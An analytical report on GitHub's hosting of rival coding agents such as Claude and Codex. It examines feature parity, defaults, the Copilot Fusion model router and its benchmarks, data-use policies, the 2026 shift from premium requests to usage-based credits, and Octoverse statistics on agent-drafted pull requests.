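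A second way in opened in June 2026, when GitHub announced agent apps at Microsoft's Build conference. These are partner-built agents that customers can add to their GitHub workflows, and a team can assign an issue to one much as it would to Claude. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* gives the first nine partners:

- LaunchDarkly, whose software lets companies switch features on and off for selected users
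- Amplitude, which analyses how people use a product
- Bright, Sonar and Endor Labs, which look for faults and security problems
- Octopus Deploy and PagerDuty, which help teams release software and respond when it breaks
- Packfiles, which helps companies move their code to GitHub
- Miro, the online whiteboard

None of the nine partners is known mainly for a general coding agent. They do jobs that come before or after the programming, so they make GitHub more useful without taking much work from Copilot. GitHub would choose partners like these if it wanted only complements, but it had already let in its two most dangerous competitors, which suggests that it wasn't limiting access to companies that posed no threat.

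### What outside agents can do

Once admitted, Claude and Codex got the same security scans as Copilot's agent and the same limits on what they could change, but not all the same features.

| Feature | Copilot's own agent | Claude and Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Start from an issue, a pull request comment or the mobile app | Yes | Yes |
| Unattended background sessions in VS Code, February 2026 | Yes | No |
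| Choice of model on GitHub's website | Before mid-April 2026 | From 14 April 2026 |
| Copilot's command-line tool | Yes | Promised in February, but not on GitHub's June list of places to use them |
| Cloud sessions started from VS Code, December 2026 | Yes | No |

Some of these gaps have narrowed. GitHub marked background sessions "Copilot only" in February, but that restriction matters less now that the Agent Host can keep Claude and Codex sessions running. Model selection for Claude and Codex took nearly ten weeks to arrive. GitHub described it as working "just like Copilot cloud agent", so Copilot's agent already had it.

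The last row of the table is more worrying, because outside agents have lost something they had in February. The loss may be temporary, since Microsoft is rebuilding how VS Code handles sessions.

New models also seem to reach the outside agents late. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, but GitHub's May list of models for the Claude agent didn't include it. The list included it by June. OpenAI also released GPT-5.5 in April, but in June Codex users on GitHub still had nothing newer than GPT-5.4. Documentation can lag behind a product, and the labs may have caused some of the delay. Still, it is odd that a GitHub customer can get OpenAI's latest model through Copilot but not through OpenAI's own agent.

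Meanwhile, GitHub has built much more around Copilot. In the Copilot app, a desktop program introduced in June, a feature called Agent Merge follows a pull request until it is ready, fixes failing checks, answers reviewers and, if the developer allows it, completes the merge. In October GitHub (2026) added projects, in which a user describes a goal and Copilot runs as many agents as the work needs, across several repositories. GitHub presents both features as things Copilot does.

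Much of this has an innocent explanation. GitHub's engineers can change Copilot's harness whenever they like, whereas a new feature for Claude may also need work from Anthropic. LeMagIT's *GitHub Copilot s’insère plus profondément dans la chaîne de livraison logicielle* (2026) also described GitHub's autumn releases as partly a necessary effort to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI, and a company that is behind will put most of its engineers on its own product. But whatever the cause, customers get the fullest version of GitHub when they use Copilot.

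### What customers get by default

Many people never change a default, so a host can favour its own product without removing anyone else's. The most important default is in VS Code, where new sessions use the Copilot harness unless the developer picks another. GitHub is also asking users of the outgoing Local harness to move to Copilot's, and doesn't suggest Claude or Codex. Most software companies would do the same in their own editor, but to give the harnesses equal prominence, GitHub would have to ask new users to choose one.

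GitHub requires customers on both individual and company plans to switch on outside agents before using them. The rule is less one-sided than it sounds, because administrators on company plans also had to enable GitHub's own agent when it was introduced in 2025. Employers have good reason to decide which suppliers may read their code, and Claude and Codex bring in two more.

Model defaults are harder to judge. On 17 November 2026, GitHub added two Microsoft models, MAI Code 2 and the cheaper MAI Code 2 Flash. According to GitHub (2026), they were available automatically to companies that had kept the standard settings, unless an administrator opted out. Eight days earlier, GitHub had added Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 but left it off by default for the same companies, a difference that looks like favouritism.

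However, GitHub says it generally enables new models automatically, and Fable 5.2 is unusual in requiring data retention by default. A company that has promised its clients that nobody will keep their code would have good reason to object if it found such a model already enabled. GitHub announced Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in the same notice as Fable 5.2 and mentioned no special policy for it. Only a Microsoft model with the same retention terms would show whether GitHub applies one rule to everyone.

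Copilot is also becoming part of the standard GitHub Enterprise package. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub launches Copilot Fusion as agents start 40% of pull requests* that since 28 October, Enterprise customers have been able to use every Copilot feature without a separate subscription, paying only for what they use. This may also put Claude and Codex in front of more companies, since both are available through Copilot. But a business that already has Copilot has one less reason to go directly to Anthropic or OpenAI.

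The Auto setting, which chooses a model for the user, is little threat to neutrality within the Claude and Codex agents, because in each it can pick only from one company's models. In Copilot's own harness, GitHub has replaced Auto with something more ambitious.

### Copilot Fusion

Copilot Fusion, which appears in Copilot's menu of models, is a system that chooses among models. GitHub released a test version, HydraFusion, in its command-line tool in late summer 2026 and extended it to VS Code and the Copilot app on 30 September (GitHub, 2026). It released the finished product on 28 October. Preview users who had selected Auto moved to Fusion automatically.

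For each request, Fusion uses one of three methods:

- **Single:** one model does the whole task.
- **Cascade:** a cheap model tries first. A check then decides whether the result is good enough or a stronger model should take over.
- **Critique:** one model writes a draft, another reviews it, and the first revises its work. In HydraFusion the reviewer came from a different family of models and could not edit the code.

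Cascade shows where the savings come from. If the cheap model costs *c*, the check costs *j*, the strong model costs *s*, and a share *a* of the cheap model's attempts pass, then the average cost of a task is

c + j + (1 − a) × s

Suppose, using made-up prices, that the cheap model costs $1, the check 20 cents and the strong model $5. If 70% of first attempts pass, the average cost is $2.70, which is 46% less than using the strong model every time. Cascade saves money as long as more than 24% of first attempts pass, because the cheap model and the check together cost $1.20, which is 24% of $5. This assumes that the check is reliable. If it lets bad work through, the developer has to fix that work later, which reduces the saving.

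Routing also reduces the effect of a supplier's price increase on customers. In the same example, if the strong model's maker raises its price from $5 to $6, a customer who uses only that model pays 20% more, while a Cascade customer pays 11% more ($3 instead of $2.70). GitHub can reduce even that increase by sending the hard cases to another company's model, and the developer may never notice. Because the developer has chosen Fusion, a model's maker now has to get GitHub's software to select its model instead of persuading the developer.

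This puts the complement strategy into practice, since it makes models more interchangeable and leaves GitHub in control of the part customers see. GitHub's *Project HydraFusion* explains that GitHub can add new models to the pool as they appear. This flexibility has limits. Critique is useful partly because different companies' models make different mistakes, so GitHub needs at least two good suppliers. It also can't replace the best model with a worse one on difficult work without customers eventually noticing.

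### How well Fusion works

GitHub tested HydraFusion on three sets of programming tasks, with Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as comparisons. TerminalBench 2.1 consists of multi-step jobs on a command line. DeepSWE asks for repairs that involve many files in a large project. CheckpointBench is GitHub's own test, built from real Copilot sessions on public repositories. Quality meant the share of tasks that the system verifiably got right, and the estimated cost included every draft, review and retry. The results against Opus 5 were:

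| Test | Estimated cost | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.1 | 67% lower | 4.9 points higher |
| DeepSWE | 36% lower | 1.5 points lower |
| CheckpointBench | 65% lower | 0.1 points lower |

The figures probably make HydraFusion look better than it is. GitHub reported its best configuration after repeatedly refining the routing rules on the same three tests, so the rules may suit those tests better than other tasks. Every model ran at a medium reasoning setting, so Opus 5 was not at full strength. GitHub acknowledged that the numbers were specific to these conditions, and that the preview worked best on a single, well-defined request.

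An outside test supports the claim about cost. Artificial Analysis' *GitHub Copilot Fusion orchestrates Anthropic and OpenAI models* (2026) ran Fusion at its highest setting, Max, on its index of coding agents. Fusion scored 60 and averaged $5.59 per task, while Claude Code with Opus 5.5 scored 62 and averaged $11.42. Franzen (2026) calculates in *GitHub Copilot Fusion mixes models to achieve near-Opus 5.5 coding performance* that Fusion was about 51% cheaper. Satya Nadella gave the figure as "up to 77%" on LinkedIn.

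The index averages three benchmarks. Fusion narrowly led on Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 71, but scored 51 on FrontierCode, behind Claude Code's 56. GitHub had a longer record of development runs on Terminal-Bench than on any other family of tests, so Fusion may be somewhat better at that kind of task than at programming in general. In November, GitHub (2026) reported that Fusion Max completed 71.2% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.1, 5.4 points ahead of both Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, and cost 57% less than Opus 5.5 and 88% less than Fable 5.2.

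Artificial Analysis also tested Devin Fusion, a similarly named product from Cognition that combines Opus 5.5 with a small OpenAI model. It scored 62 at $8 per task, which makes it slightly more accurate by this measure than Copilot Fusion, GitHub's newest product, but also more expensive. Devin is one of the agents that GitHub promised its customers and never delivered, and it competes directly with GitHub's own product.

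### Where Microsoft's models come in

In October, Fusion chose among models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Artificial Analysis. Three weeks later, GitHub added Microsoft's MAI Code 2 to Fusion Standard, the setting for everyday work. On the same day, it added Claude Sonnet 5.5 to Max and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to High, the middle setting.

Earlier MAI-Code models handled lighter jobs, but GitHub also recommends MAI Code 2 for complex work, such as difficult debugging and changes across many files. Microsoft says that, averaged over four benchmarks, it reaches 98% of one rival model's performance at 40% of the cost, and 96% of another's at 5%. TrustList's *MAI Code 2* (2026) notes that these costs reflect a 50% promotional discount. At full price they would double to about 80% and 10%, which makes the first comparison much less impressive. Microsoft also says it hasn't yet tuned the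 model for very long tasks, where the strongest rival agents are most useful.

If these results hold up, a fair router would often pick MAI Code 2 for routine jobs because it is cheap and nearly as good, and customers would benefit. But a router biased toward Microsoft would pick it too, and GitHub doesn't appear to have published how often Fusion uses each model or the scores behind the choice. Microsoft keeps more of the money when Fusion uses a Microsoft model, so a small bias in the check that accepts or rejects a cheap model's draft could earn the company a lot, and very few customers could detect the bias.

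GitHub has given large customers some protection. According to GitHub (2026), an enterprise administrator can see which models Fusion draws on and remove any of them from Fusion without blocking it elsewhere. A company could therefore run a decent test of whether MAI Code 2 is worth including by removing it for half its teams, then comparing the cost and the number of rejected pull requests after a month. Individual subscribers have no administrator to run this test, but they can still pick a model by hand.

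Administrators can also make Fusion the default for everyone in the company. AT&T is already using Fusion Standard. In a comment that GitHub published, one of its engineers said that developers used to pick a powerful model for a hard task and forget to switch back. GitHub is also offering a temporary 30% discount on model costs inside Fusion. These attractions all draw people towards Copilot's harness. A customer who wants Anthropic's model can sometimes get it through Fusion without opening Anthropic's agent.

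### What GitHub can learn from the data

HydraFusion's routing rules came partly from observing how developers use Copilot on real tasks. This isn't improper, and it should improve the product. But because Copilot carries models from all the main labs, GitHub can compare how they perform on similar work. Anthropic sees how developers use Claude and OpenAI sees how they use Codex, but neither has the full comparison.

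GitHub widened its use of this material in 2026. In March it announced a policy, effective 24 April, that allows it to train AI models on interaction data from Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opt out. Interaction data includes what a user types, what the model returns, and the surrounding code. Copilot Business and Copilot Enterprise customers are exempt. The policy allows GitHub to share the data with Microsoft but not with outside model companies.

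The last provision protects users' privacy, and most of them would probably object if GitHub sent their sessions to every lab. It also gives Microsoft session data that its competitors can't get. If Microsoft used this data to train later MAI-Code models, developers working with Claude in Copilot could be helping to improve a competitor to Claude. Neither company appears to have said whether sessions with rivals' models or agents contribute to MAI-Code, though both could easily disclose this.

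GitHub also sends information to the labs and their cloud suppliers, because they run many of the models. In 2025 GitHub's documentation listed Amazon, Anthropic and Google as hosts for Claude models, Google for Gemini, and xAI for Grok. OpenAI's models ran on its own servers or on Microsoft's Azure. A developer's prompt to Claude could therefore leave Microsoft's systems. A security team may reasonably prefer a model that Microsoft hosts, and that preference would help MAI Code 2 even if GitHub treated every model fairly.

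Amazon has faced a similar conflict. In December 2022 it promised the European Commission that its retail business would not use private data about independent sellers on its marketplace. GitHub could similarly promise that nobody training Microsoft's models may use sessions involving a competitor's model or agent. That would deprive Microsoft of some useful data, which may be why the company hasn't offered it.

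### What happened on other platforms

Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu (2018), in *Competing with complementors*, studied how Amazon competes with independent sellers on its own site. Over about ten months, Amazon began selling 3% of the sellers' products in the study. It was more likely to do this where sellers were already doing well, and the affected sellers were then less inclined to expand on the site. Shoppers benefited from cheaper shipping, and demand for the products rose.

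Microsoft's coding models match Amazon's pattern more closely than GitHub's agents do. GitHub seems to have done the reverse with agents, since it had Copilot's agent before it invited Claude and Codex in. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were already popular in Copilot when Microsoft released MAI Code 2 to compete for the same work. The Amazon findings suggest that customers may benefit from this competition while the labs become more reluctant to invest in GitHub. If so, the first sign would probably be neglected integrations rather than a public departure.

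*Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Jens Foerderer and colleagues, 2018) reports a more encouraging result from Google's launch of its Photos app on Android in 2015. Using data on 6,620 apps, Foerderer and colleagues estimated that competing photo apps became 9.6% more likely to release a major update than similar apps that Google's move didn't affect. They attributed this mostly to the extra attention that Google brought to photo apps.

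That benefit is less likely on GitHub. Claude and Codex hardly need Microsoft to draw attention to them, and a developer using Fusion may not know which company's model wrote the code, whereas Android's photo apps kept their own names and users. Together, the two studies suggest that an owner's competing product isn't always bad for rival products, and that it matters a great deal whether customers can still see and choose those rivals.

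### Would unfairness drive developers away?

Executives such as Jared Palmer and Jay Parikh answer the sceptics with a practical argument that GitHub needs to be open. In their view, if GitHub closed the platform, developers who prefer Claude would use it somewhere else and might eventually take their code with them.

The threat is believable because many developers were using Claude Code and Codex before Copilot offered either. GitHub would gain little from removing the two agents and might lose subscriptions. It also adds competitors' new models promptly, even when they compete with Microsoft's own. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol reached Copilot on the same day as Microsoft's MAI Code 2.

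But this pressure works only against changes that developers notice. They would see at once if Claude disappeared from the menu. They might put up with a feature that arrives three months late, and they would have no way of knowing if Fusion sent Anthropic a tenth less work than the quality of its models justified. Leaving GitHub is also much easier for one programmer than for a bank with ten years of issues and review rules there.

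Mitch Ashley's 2025 phrase, "semi-neutral", still seems about right. GitHub has let in its strongest rivals and treated their models well, but it gives their agents fewer features and less prominence than Copilot. Fusion could shift the balance further towards Microsoft without any announcement. GitHub could ease that worry with little effort by publishing, every few months, the share of Fusion's work that goes to each company's models and how often developers accept the results.

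## Who pays when one subscription includes rivals' agents

Customers can check whether GitHub's pricing is neutral more easily than they can check Fusion's choices. When GitHub added Claude and Codex to Copilot in February 2026, it charged nothing extra for the subscription and counted each agent session as one premium request. TechRadar said formal pricing would probably come later. It came within four months, because a long session could use a hundred times more computing than the customer had paid for.

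### The launch price

Each paid Copilot plan included a monthly allowance of premium requests. The table shows the prices and allowances from GitHub's documentation. The allowances match those for February in UserJot's *GitHub Copilot Pricing 2026*.

| Plan | Monthly price | Premium requests per month | Price per included request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | 300 | 3.3 cents |
| Pro+ | $39 | 1,500 | 2.6 cents |
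| Business | $19 per user | 300 per user | 6.3 cents |
| Enterprise | $39 per user | 1,000 per user | 3.9 cents |

An extra request cost 4 cents on any of these plans. The price per included request is an upper limit because the subscription also covered code completion and other features.

GitHub had designed this unit for chat. It counted only the user's prompts, and anything an agent did by itself, such as opening files or running tests, was free. A question the model answered in five seconds and a task that took Claude most of an hour could therefore each use one request.

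GitHub did allow for differences between models by giving each a multiplier. According to its documentation from around the launch, this was 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 3 for the more expensive Claude Opus 4.5, and zero for a few small models. Each session with Copilot's own agent used one request times the model's multiplier. The launch notice for Claude and Codex mentioned no multiplier, though GitHub's later rules applied one. If the Claude agent was running Opus in February, it may have been cheaper than GitHub's own agent with the same model. This is hard to confirm because users couldn't choose Claude's model until April.

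### What a session was worth

AI companies usually charge for models by the token, a short piece of text that is often part of a word. Agents use a lot of tokens because the harness resends the conversation so far to the model for each new step. To keep the cost down, the companies store text they have already processed and charge much less to reuse it.

GitHub's *How model pricing works* gave these rates in June 2026 for Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, per million tokens:

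- $5 for ordinary input
- $6.25 for input that the supplier stores for reuse
- 50 cents for stored input that the model uses again
- $25 for output

Suppose Claude fixes a difficult bug by calling one of these models 80 times. The conversation grows to 120,000 tokens, and each call reuses an average of 60,000 stored tokens. In a short session, Claude makes a small correction in 10 calls, each of which reuses an average of 10,000 stored tokens. The token counts below are assumptions, and real sessions vary widely.

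| | Long session, tokens | Long session, cost | Short session, tokens | Short session, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored input used again | 4,800,000 | $2.40 | 100,000 | $0.05 |
| New input, stored | 120,000 | $0.75 | 20,000 | $0.125 |
| Output | 40,000 | $1.00 | 3,000 | $0.075 |
| **Total** | | **$4.15** | | **$0.25** |

At 4 cents per premium request, the customer paid about 1% of the $4.15 list price for the long session and about a sixth of the list price for the short one. With the Opus multiplier of 3, the long session would have cost the customer 12 cents, still only about 3% of its list price.

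By contrast, the Indiana Office of Technology, which runs computing services for the state government, estimates that a typical chat exchange with Opus costs about 3.5 cents at the same rates. A Copilot user who spent three extra requests on one paid 12 cents. In effect, people who asked Opus short questions were helping to pay for people who gave it long jobs.

At Anthropic's list price, three long sessions would have cost GitHub more than the $10 a month that a Pro subscriber pays. Ten would have cost more than the $39 a month for Pro+, and the subscriber would still have had 1,490 requests left. GitHub may have paid less than the list price, but even at half price, one long session would have cost it about $2.08.

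GitHub priced long sessions with its own agent in much the same way as sessions with Claude and Codex, and had done so before those two arrived. It therefore seems more likely that GitHub added them to a system that already undercharged for agent work than that it set the price to draw customers back from Anthropic and OpenAI. The pricing may still have worked as a subsidy for that purpose.

### The sign-up pause in April

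GitHub first tried to fix the problem by raising the multiplier for a new model. In mid-April it added Claude Opus 4.7 with a multiplier of 7.5, which it called promotional pricing in *Claude Opus 4.7 is generally available* (2026). For Pro+ subscribers, the model was to replace Opus 4.5 and 4.6, whose multiplier had been 3. Anthropic's price per token hadn't changed from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7, as AllThings.How pointed out. At 7.5 requests, or 30 cents, the long session would still have cost the customer about a fourteenth of the list price.

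GitHub took stronger measures within days. On 20 April, GitHub (2026) stopped accepting new subscribers to Pro, Pro+ and the student plan, removed Opus models from Pro, and tightened the usage limits on individual plans. Anyone unhappy with the changes could cancel and get a refund. Two days later, GitHub paused self-service sign-ups to Copilot Business for organisations on its Free and Team plans.

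GitHub turned away paying customers even though it was competing hard for them. It said that it wanted to protect service for existing subscribers, and that agents working for long periods and in parallel had strained its infrastructure and pricing. It admitted that "a handful of requests" now commonly cost more than the plan price. If that was true of a typical new subscriber, each sign-up could have added to GitHub's losses.

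The limits also made the allowance harder to understand. GitHub capped the tokens a person could use per session and per week, separately from the number of premium requests. A subscriber with hundreds of requests left could still be unable to choose a model until the following week.

### From requests to credits

On 27 April GitHub announced that it would replace premium requests with AI credits on 1 June. One credit is worth one US cent, and the number a task uses depends on the model and how many tokens it processes. Rodriguez wrote in the announcement that GitHub had "absorbed much of the escalating inference cost", meaning the cost of running the models, and that the old system was "no longer sustainable".

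Subscription prices stayed the same, and each plan was to include credits equal to its price, so a $39 subscription would come with $39 of model use. Code completion remained free on paid plans. Companies could pool their employees' credits, set budgets for departments or individuals, and decide whether work should stop when the pool ran out.

Customers had two main objections, the first being that the change was a price increase in disguise. CloudZero, which sells software for controlling cloud costs, quotes one customer as saying, "You will get less, but pay the same price." This was true for anyone who used agents heavily, but many people who only chatted got more. A Business user had 300 premium requests before June, enough for 300 questions to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The Indiana Office of Technology estimates that the 1,900 credits that replaced them cover about 905 short exchanges with the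 same model.

Light users did lose the free basic model that the old system let people use after they ran out of premium requests. Neowin's *It's official* noted that this option would disappear, so people who run out now have to buy more credits, move to a higher plan or wait for the next month.

The second objection was that the bills would be hard to predict. In *GitHub Copilot to Move to Usage-Based Pricing in June* (Foley, 2026), Rob Sanfilippo, an analyst at the advisory firm Directions on Microsoft, says that credit use depends on things customers can't easily predict or govern, such as the number of tokens. Agents make the bills even harder to predict, because an agent such as Claude might misunderstand a failing test and try the same repair 20 times. GitHub paid for most of that waste until June, when the cost passed to customers. GitHub did let customers preview the new bills in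 May.

Annual Pro and Pro+ subscribers could keep premium requests until their plans expired, but at higher multipliers. According to the technology blog devtake, the multiplier rose from 1 to 6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and reached 27 for Opus. At 4 cents a request, every Opus prompt then cost $1.08. No single multiplier could have suited both the long session and the short chat exchange, since $1.08 was well below the list price of the first and about 30 times the list price of the second.

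### How far the credits go

GitHub softened the change from June to August by giving existing Business customers $30 of credits per user each month and Enterprise customers $70. DevTools Review's *GitHub Copilot's Included Credits Drop on 1 September 2026* (2026) calculated that the end of this promotion cut included use by 37% for Business and 44% for Enterprise without changing the subscription price.

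Individual subscribers did better. GitHub's *Copilot individual plan sign-ups are reopening* (2026) announced a gradual reopening to new subscribers on 17 June, along with a new top plan, Max. By late August, individual plans also included extra credits, which GitHub calls a flex allotment, on top of those that match the subscription price. ChangeRadar's *GitHub Copilot* lists total credits of $15 for Pro, $70 for Pro+ and $200 for the $100 Max plan. On 28 August GitHub (2026) said it was reopening Business and Enterprise sign-ups too.

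The table shows how many of the long sessions each plan's monthly included credits would cover at the June rates. It leaves out Pro, which no longer offered Opus.

| Plan | Monthly price | Included credits by September 2026 | Long Opus sessions covered | Old allowance of premium requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro+ | $39 | $70 | 16 | 1,500 |
| Max | $100 | $200 | 48 | None (new plan) |
| Business | $19 per user | $19 per user | 4 | 300 per user |
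| Enterprise | $39 per user | $39 per user | 9 | 1,000 per user |

Few people could have supervised 1,500 agent sessions in a month, so the old allowances didn't reflect realistic use. Nine sessions a month is too few for a programmer who gives Claude a hard task every morning.

The credits cover only the model. GitHub says that Claude and Codex sessions also use GitHub Actions minutes, which cover the temporary machine. GitHub was already charging minutes for its own agent in 2025. GitHub plans include some minutes, and customers pay only when those run out. At an assumed rate of one cent a minute, a 45-minute machine run adds 45 cents to the long session, for a total of $4.60. The short session, if it takes five minutes, costs 30 cents in total. GitHub's 59-minute limit makes the machine unlikely to be the main expense in a long Opus session.

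Model prices have fallen since then. The late November version of GitHub's *How model pricing works* lists lower rates for newer Claude models, and the bill now depends heavily on which model is used. The table applies those rates to the token counts from the long session and excludes machine time.

| Model | Company | Cost of the same tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $3.76 |
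| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $2.36 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | $1.18 |
| MAI-Code-1.1-Flash | Microsoft | $0.17 |

The comparison is rough, because a weaker model may need more attempts and a stronger one may finish in fewer steps. Microsoft's lightweight model also might not fix the bug. But customers now have a reason to care about these differences, and GitHub can compete by helping them spend less. Under premium requests, GitHub would have kept most of the savings it claims for Copilot Fusion, but now the customer gets them.

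### Copilot without a subscription

GitHub went further in October 2026 by offering GitHub Enterprise customers the option to pay only for the credits they use. Constantin reported that customers had to arrange this through GitHub's sales team at first, with self-service to follow. Companies that already had Copilot Business or Copilot Enterprise could switch or keep their existing plans.

In February, GitHub Enterprise and Copilot Enterprise together cost $60 per user per month, according to UserJot, of which Copilot was $39. Since a Copilot Enterprise seat now includes $39 of pooled credits, a company with *n* seats that uses credits worth *u* dollars pays

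- with seats: the larger of 39 × n and u
- without seats: u

This assumes that the credit rates are the same and that code completion is free either way. A company with 1,000 developers that uses $15,000 of credits a month would pay $39,000 with a seat for everyone and $15,000 under the new offer. If it used $60,000, it would pay $60,000 under both.

A careful company could already have saved much of this money by buying seats only for the people who needed them. If 300 developers did all the work in this example, their seats would cost $11,700 and the extra credits $3,300, for the same total of $15,000. With the offer, the company doesn't have to guess which 300 people those will be.

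GitHub gives up the income from credits that customers bought and never used. In return, every developer at a GitHub Enterprise customer could start using Copilot without anyone approving another seat, and could then run Claude or Codex if an administrator allowed it. The offer is easier to explain as a platform strategy than as a defence of subscriptions, because customers who accept it no longer have a Copilot subscription to cancel.

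### What GitHub earns on a rival's agent

GitHub charges for the tokens that Claude uses and doesn't appear to add a fee for Anthropic's harness. Its June rates for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were the same as Anthropic's own prices, at $5 for input and $25 for output. GitHub therefore makes money on the model only if it pays Anthropic less than the public price. For the long session, its gross profit on the model would be

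$4.15 × GitHub's discount

With a 20% discount, GitHub would keep 83 cents. With no discount, it would keep nothing and would have to make money from machine time, unused credits and the rest of the customer's GitHub bill. Large customers often negotiate discounts, but GitHub's terms with Anthropic aren't public.

On individual plans, GitHub may still be absorbing some of the cost. A Pro+ subscriber who uses all $70 of credits pays $39, so GitHub would need an average discount of at least 44% to break even on the models. On Max it would need 50%. Many subscribers won't use all their credits, so the discount GitHub actually needs is lower. GitHub evidently thinks these customers are worth some risk, but it has capped how much each of them can cost.

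The move to credits also changed GitHub's incentives. Before June, a customer who gave Claude longer tasks cost GitHub more but paid nothing extra. Now that customer pays more for longer tasks, at least after the included credits run out. GitHub also charges the same token rates whether a developer uses a Claude model in Copilot's harness or in Anthropic's, so it has less financial reason to steer developers away from Anthropic's agent.

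GitHub could still have a reason to steer users towards Microsoft's models, but this isn't certain, because it can earn more by reselling a competitor's more expensive model. At a 10% margin, GitHub would earn about 24 cents from the Opus 5.5 session, while its total charge for the same tokens with MAI-Code-1.1-Flash would be only 17 cents.

To work out what GitHub earns, an outsider would need to know its discounts from each lab and how many sessions run on Claude and Codex. It would also help to know whether Anthropic and OpenAI receive anything for their agents beyond payment for tokens. Codex is especially hard to assess because Microsoft and OpenAI share revenue under a separate agreement, so part of what GitHub pays for an OpenAI model may return to Microsoft, GitHub's owner.

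### Whether buying direct is cheaper

Who pays depends mostly on how the customer would otherwise buy the agent. If a team of five programmers each run ten of the long sessions in a month, the 50 sessions use $207.50 of tokens at the June rates.

| How the team buys Claude | Seats | Tokens beyond any included credits | Machine time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Business | $95, including $95 of credits | $112.50 | $22.50 | $230.00 |
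| Anthropic's self-service enterprise plan | $400 | $207.50 | The team's own computers | $607.50 |
| Anthropic's models by the token, with Claude Managed Agents | None | $207.50 | About $3 | $210.50 |

Machine time for Copilot is again priced at one cent a minute, assuming no free minutes are left. GitHub is much cheaper for this team than Anthropic's enterprise plan, mainly because that plan has a minimum of 20 seats. Paying Anthropic by the token is slightly cheaper than GitHub, but the team would have to set up permissions, logs and the connection to its repositories itself. Most companies would pay $20 a month to avoid that work.

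For an individual, the main alternative is Anthropic's $20 monthly plan, which includes Claude Code and, according to devtake, access to Opus. Anthropic caps subscribers' usage instead of charging by the token. A Pro+ subscriber who spends all $70 of credits on long sessions pays about $2.31 per session. Anthropic's plan is better value if its limits allow at least nine such sessions a month. Someone who also wants Codex and code completion may still prefer Pro+.

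GitHub can't easily charge much more than the labs do. Customers can already use Agentic Workflows to run Claude Code on GitHub's machines while paying Anthropic directly for the model. If GitHub raised its Claude rates well above Anthropic's, a company could move its routine agent jobs to its own Anthropic account and keep using GitHub for the rest.

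## Whether agent work stays on GitHub

A company that pays Anthropic directly for Claude Code can still keep its code on GitHub and review Claude's changes there. With Agent HQ, GitHub bet that teams would also start, supervise and pay for their agents there.

GitHub can host an agent's output without managing the agent. If a developer runs Claude Code in a terminal and then pushes the result (uploads the saved changes) to GitHub, GitHub has no part in directing the agent. If the developer instead assigns an issue to Claude through Copilot, GitHub runs the session and bills for it. Both may end in similar pull requests, so a count of agents' pull requests can't show whether GitHub's bet on managing agents is succeeding.

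### What the 40% figure counts

The best-known figures come from *Octoverse* (2026), GitHub's annual report on activity across the site, published on 28 October. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026), more than 40% of the pull requests that people and agents opened in September began with an agent's first draft, up from 17% in March. There were 110 million of them, about six times as many as in March. Octoverse totals generally include private repositories, which outside researchers can't see.

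The 40% figure covers pull requests, not lines of code, and a person may have rewritten much of an agent's draft before merging it. GitHub treats the figure as a minimum because it counts only the agents it can detect (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*). The figure includes agents' work that lands on GitHub regardless of where the developer started the agent, so GitHub may have managed most of that work or very little of it.

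The same numbers imply that pull requests with no detected agent increased too. If 110 million was just over 40% of September's total, the total was at most 275 million, so up to 165 million had no detected agent, compared with about 90 million in March by the same calculation. People may have been opening more pull requests with AI help, or GitHub may have missed many agents. This growth may not have reached every kind of project, since AI World (2026) found that human-authored work in critical open-source projects fell for two months in a row after March.

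Octoverse also reported 17.9 billion pushes between 1 October 2025 and 30 September 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined. GitHub recalculated the earlier years so the definitions matched. One push can carry several commits, and commits reached 34.3 billion, up from 12.9 billion the year before. These figures also count what reaches GitHub, and agents can inflate them. A person might commit once after an afternoon's work, but a busy agent "commits or checkpoints after nearly every action", according to GitHub engineer Brian Celenza, quoted in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up* (Smith, 2026).

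Extra saving probably explains only part of the growth. In September, commits were up more than fivefold from a year earlier, and merged pull requests, which are harder to inflate, were up nearly fourfold. Jay Parikh told the October conference, "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters." None of the Octoverse totals measures whether the merged work was any good.

### Which agents do the work

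GitHub doesn't appear to have broken down the 110 million pull requests by agent. Researchers have tried to do this for public repositories, but their results differ widely because each agent leaves different traces.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories on GitHub and other hosts for agents' bot accounts, configuration files, signatures in commit messages and tags in authors' names. They compared the commits they found with the pull requests that Li and colleagues had collected up to July 2025. Milanese and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, studied 114,134 pull requests in 391 Java repositories and classed 18,375 (16%) as agent-supported. Agents became common in that sample only from mid-2025.

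| Agent | Pull requests, to July 2025 (Li and colleagues) | Commits, to autumn 2025 (Khosravani and Mockus) | Pull requests in Java projects (Milanese and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 | 7,067 |
| Copilot's agent | 50,447 | 1,127,201 | 5,764 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 | 5,387 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 | 292 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 | 9 |

Neither column is a usable measure of market share, because each undercounts some agents. Codex has 87% of the pull requests in the first column but almost none of the commits in the second. Khosravani and Mockus explain that Codex and Cursor often work in the cloud and deliver a pull request, which the team then "squashes" into a single commit that no longer carries the agent's name. Claude Code commits directly and usually signs its work, so counting only pull requests would miss 79% of the projects where commits show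 its use.

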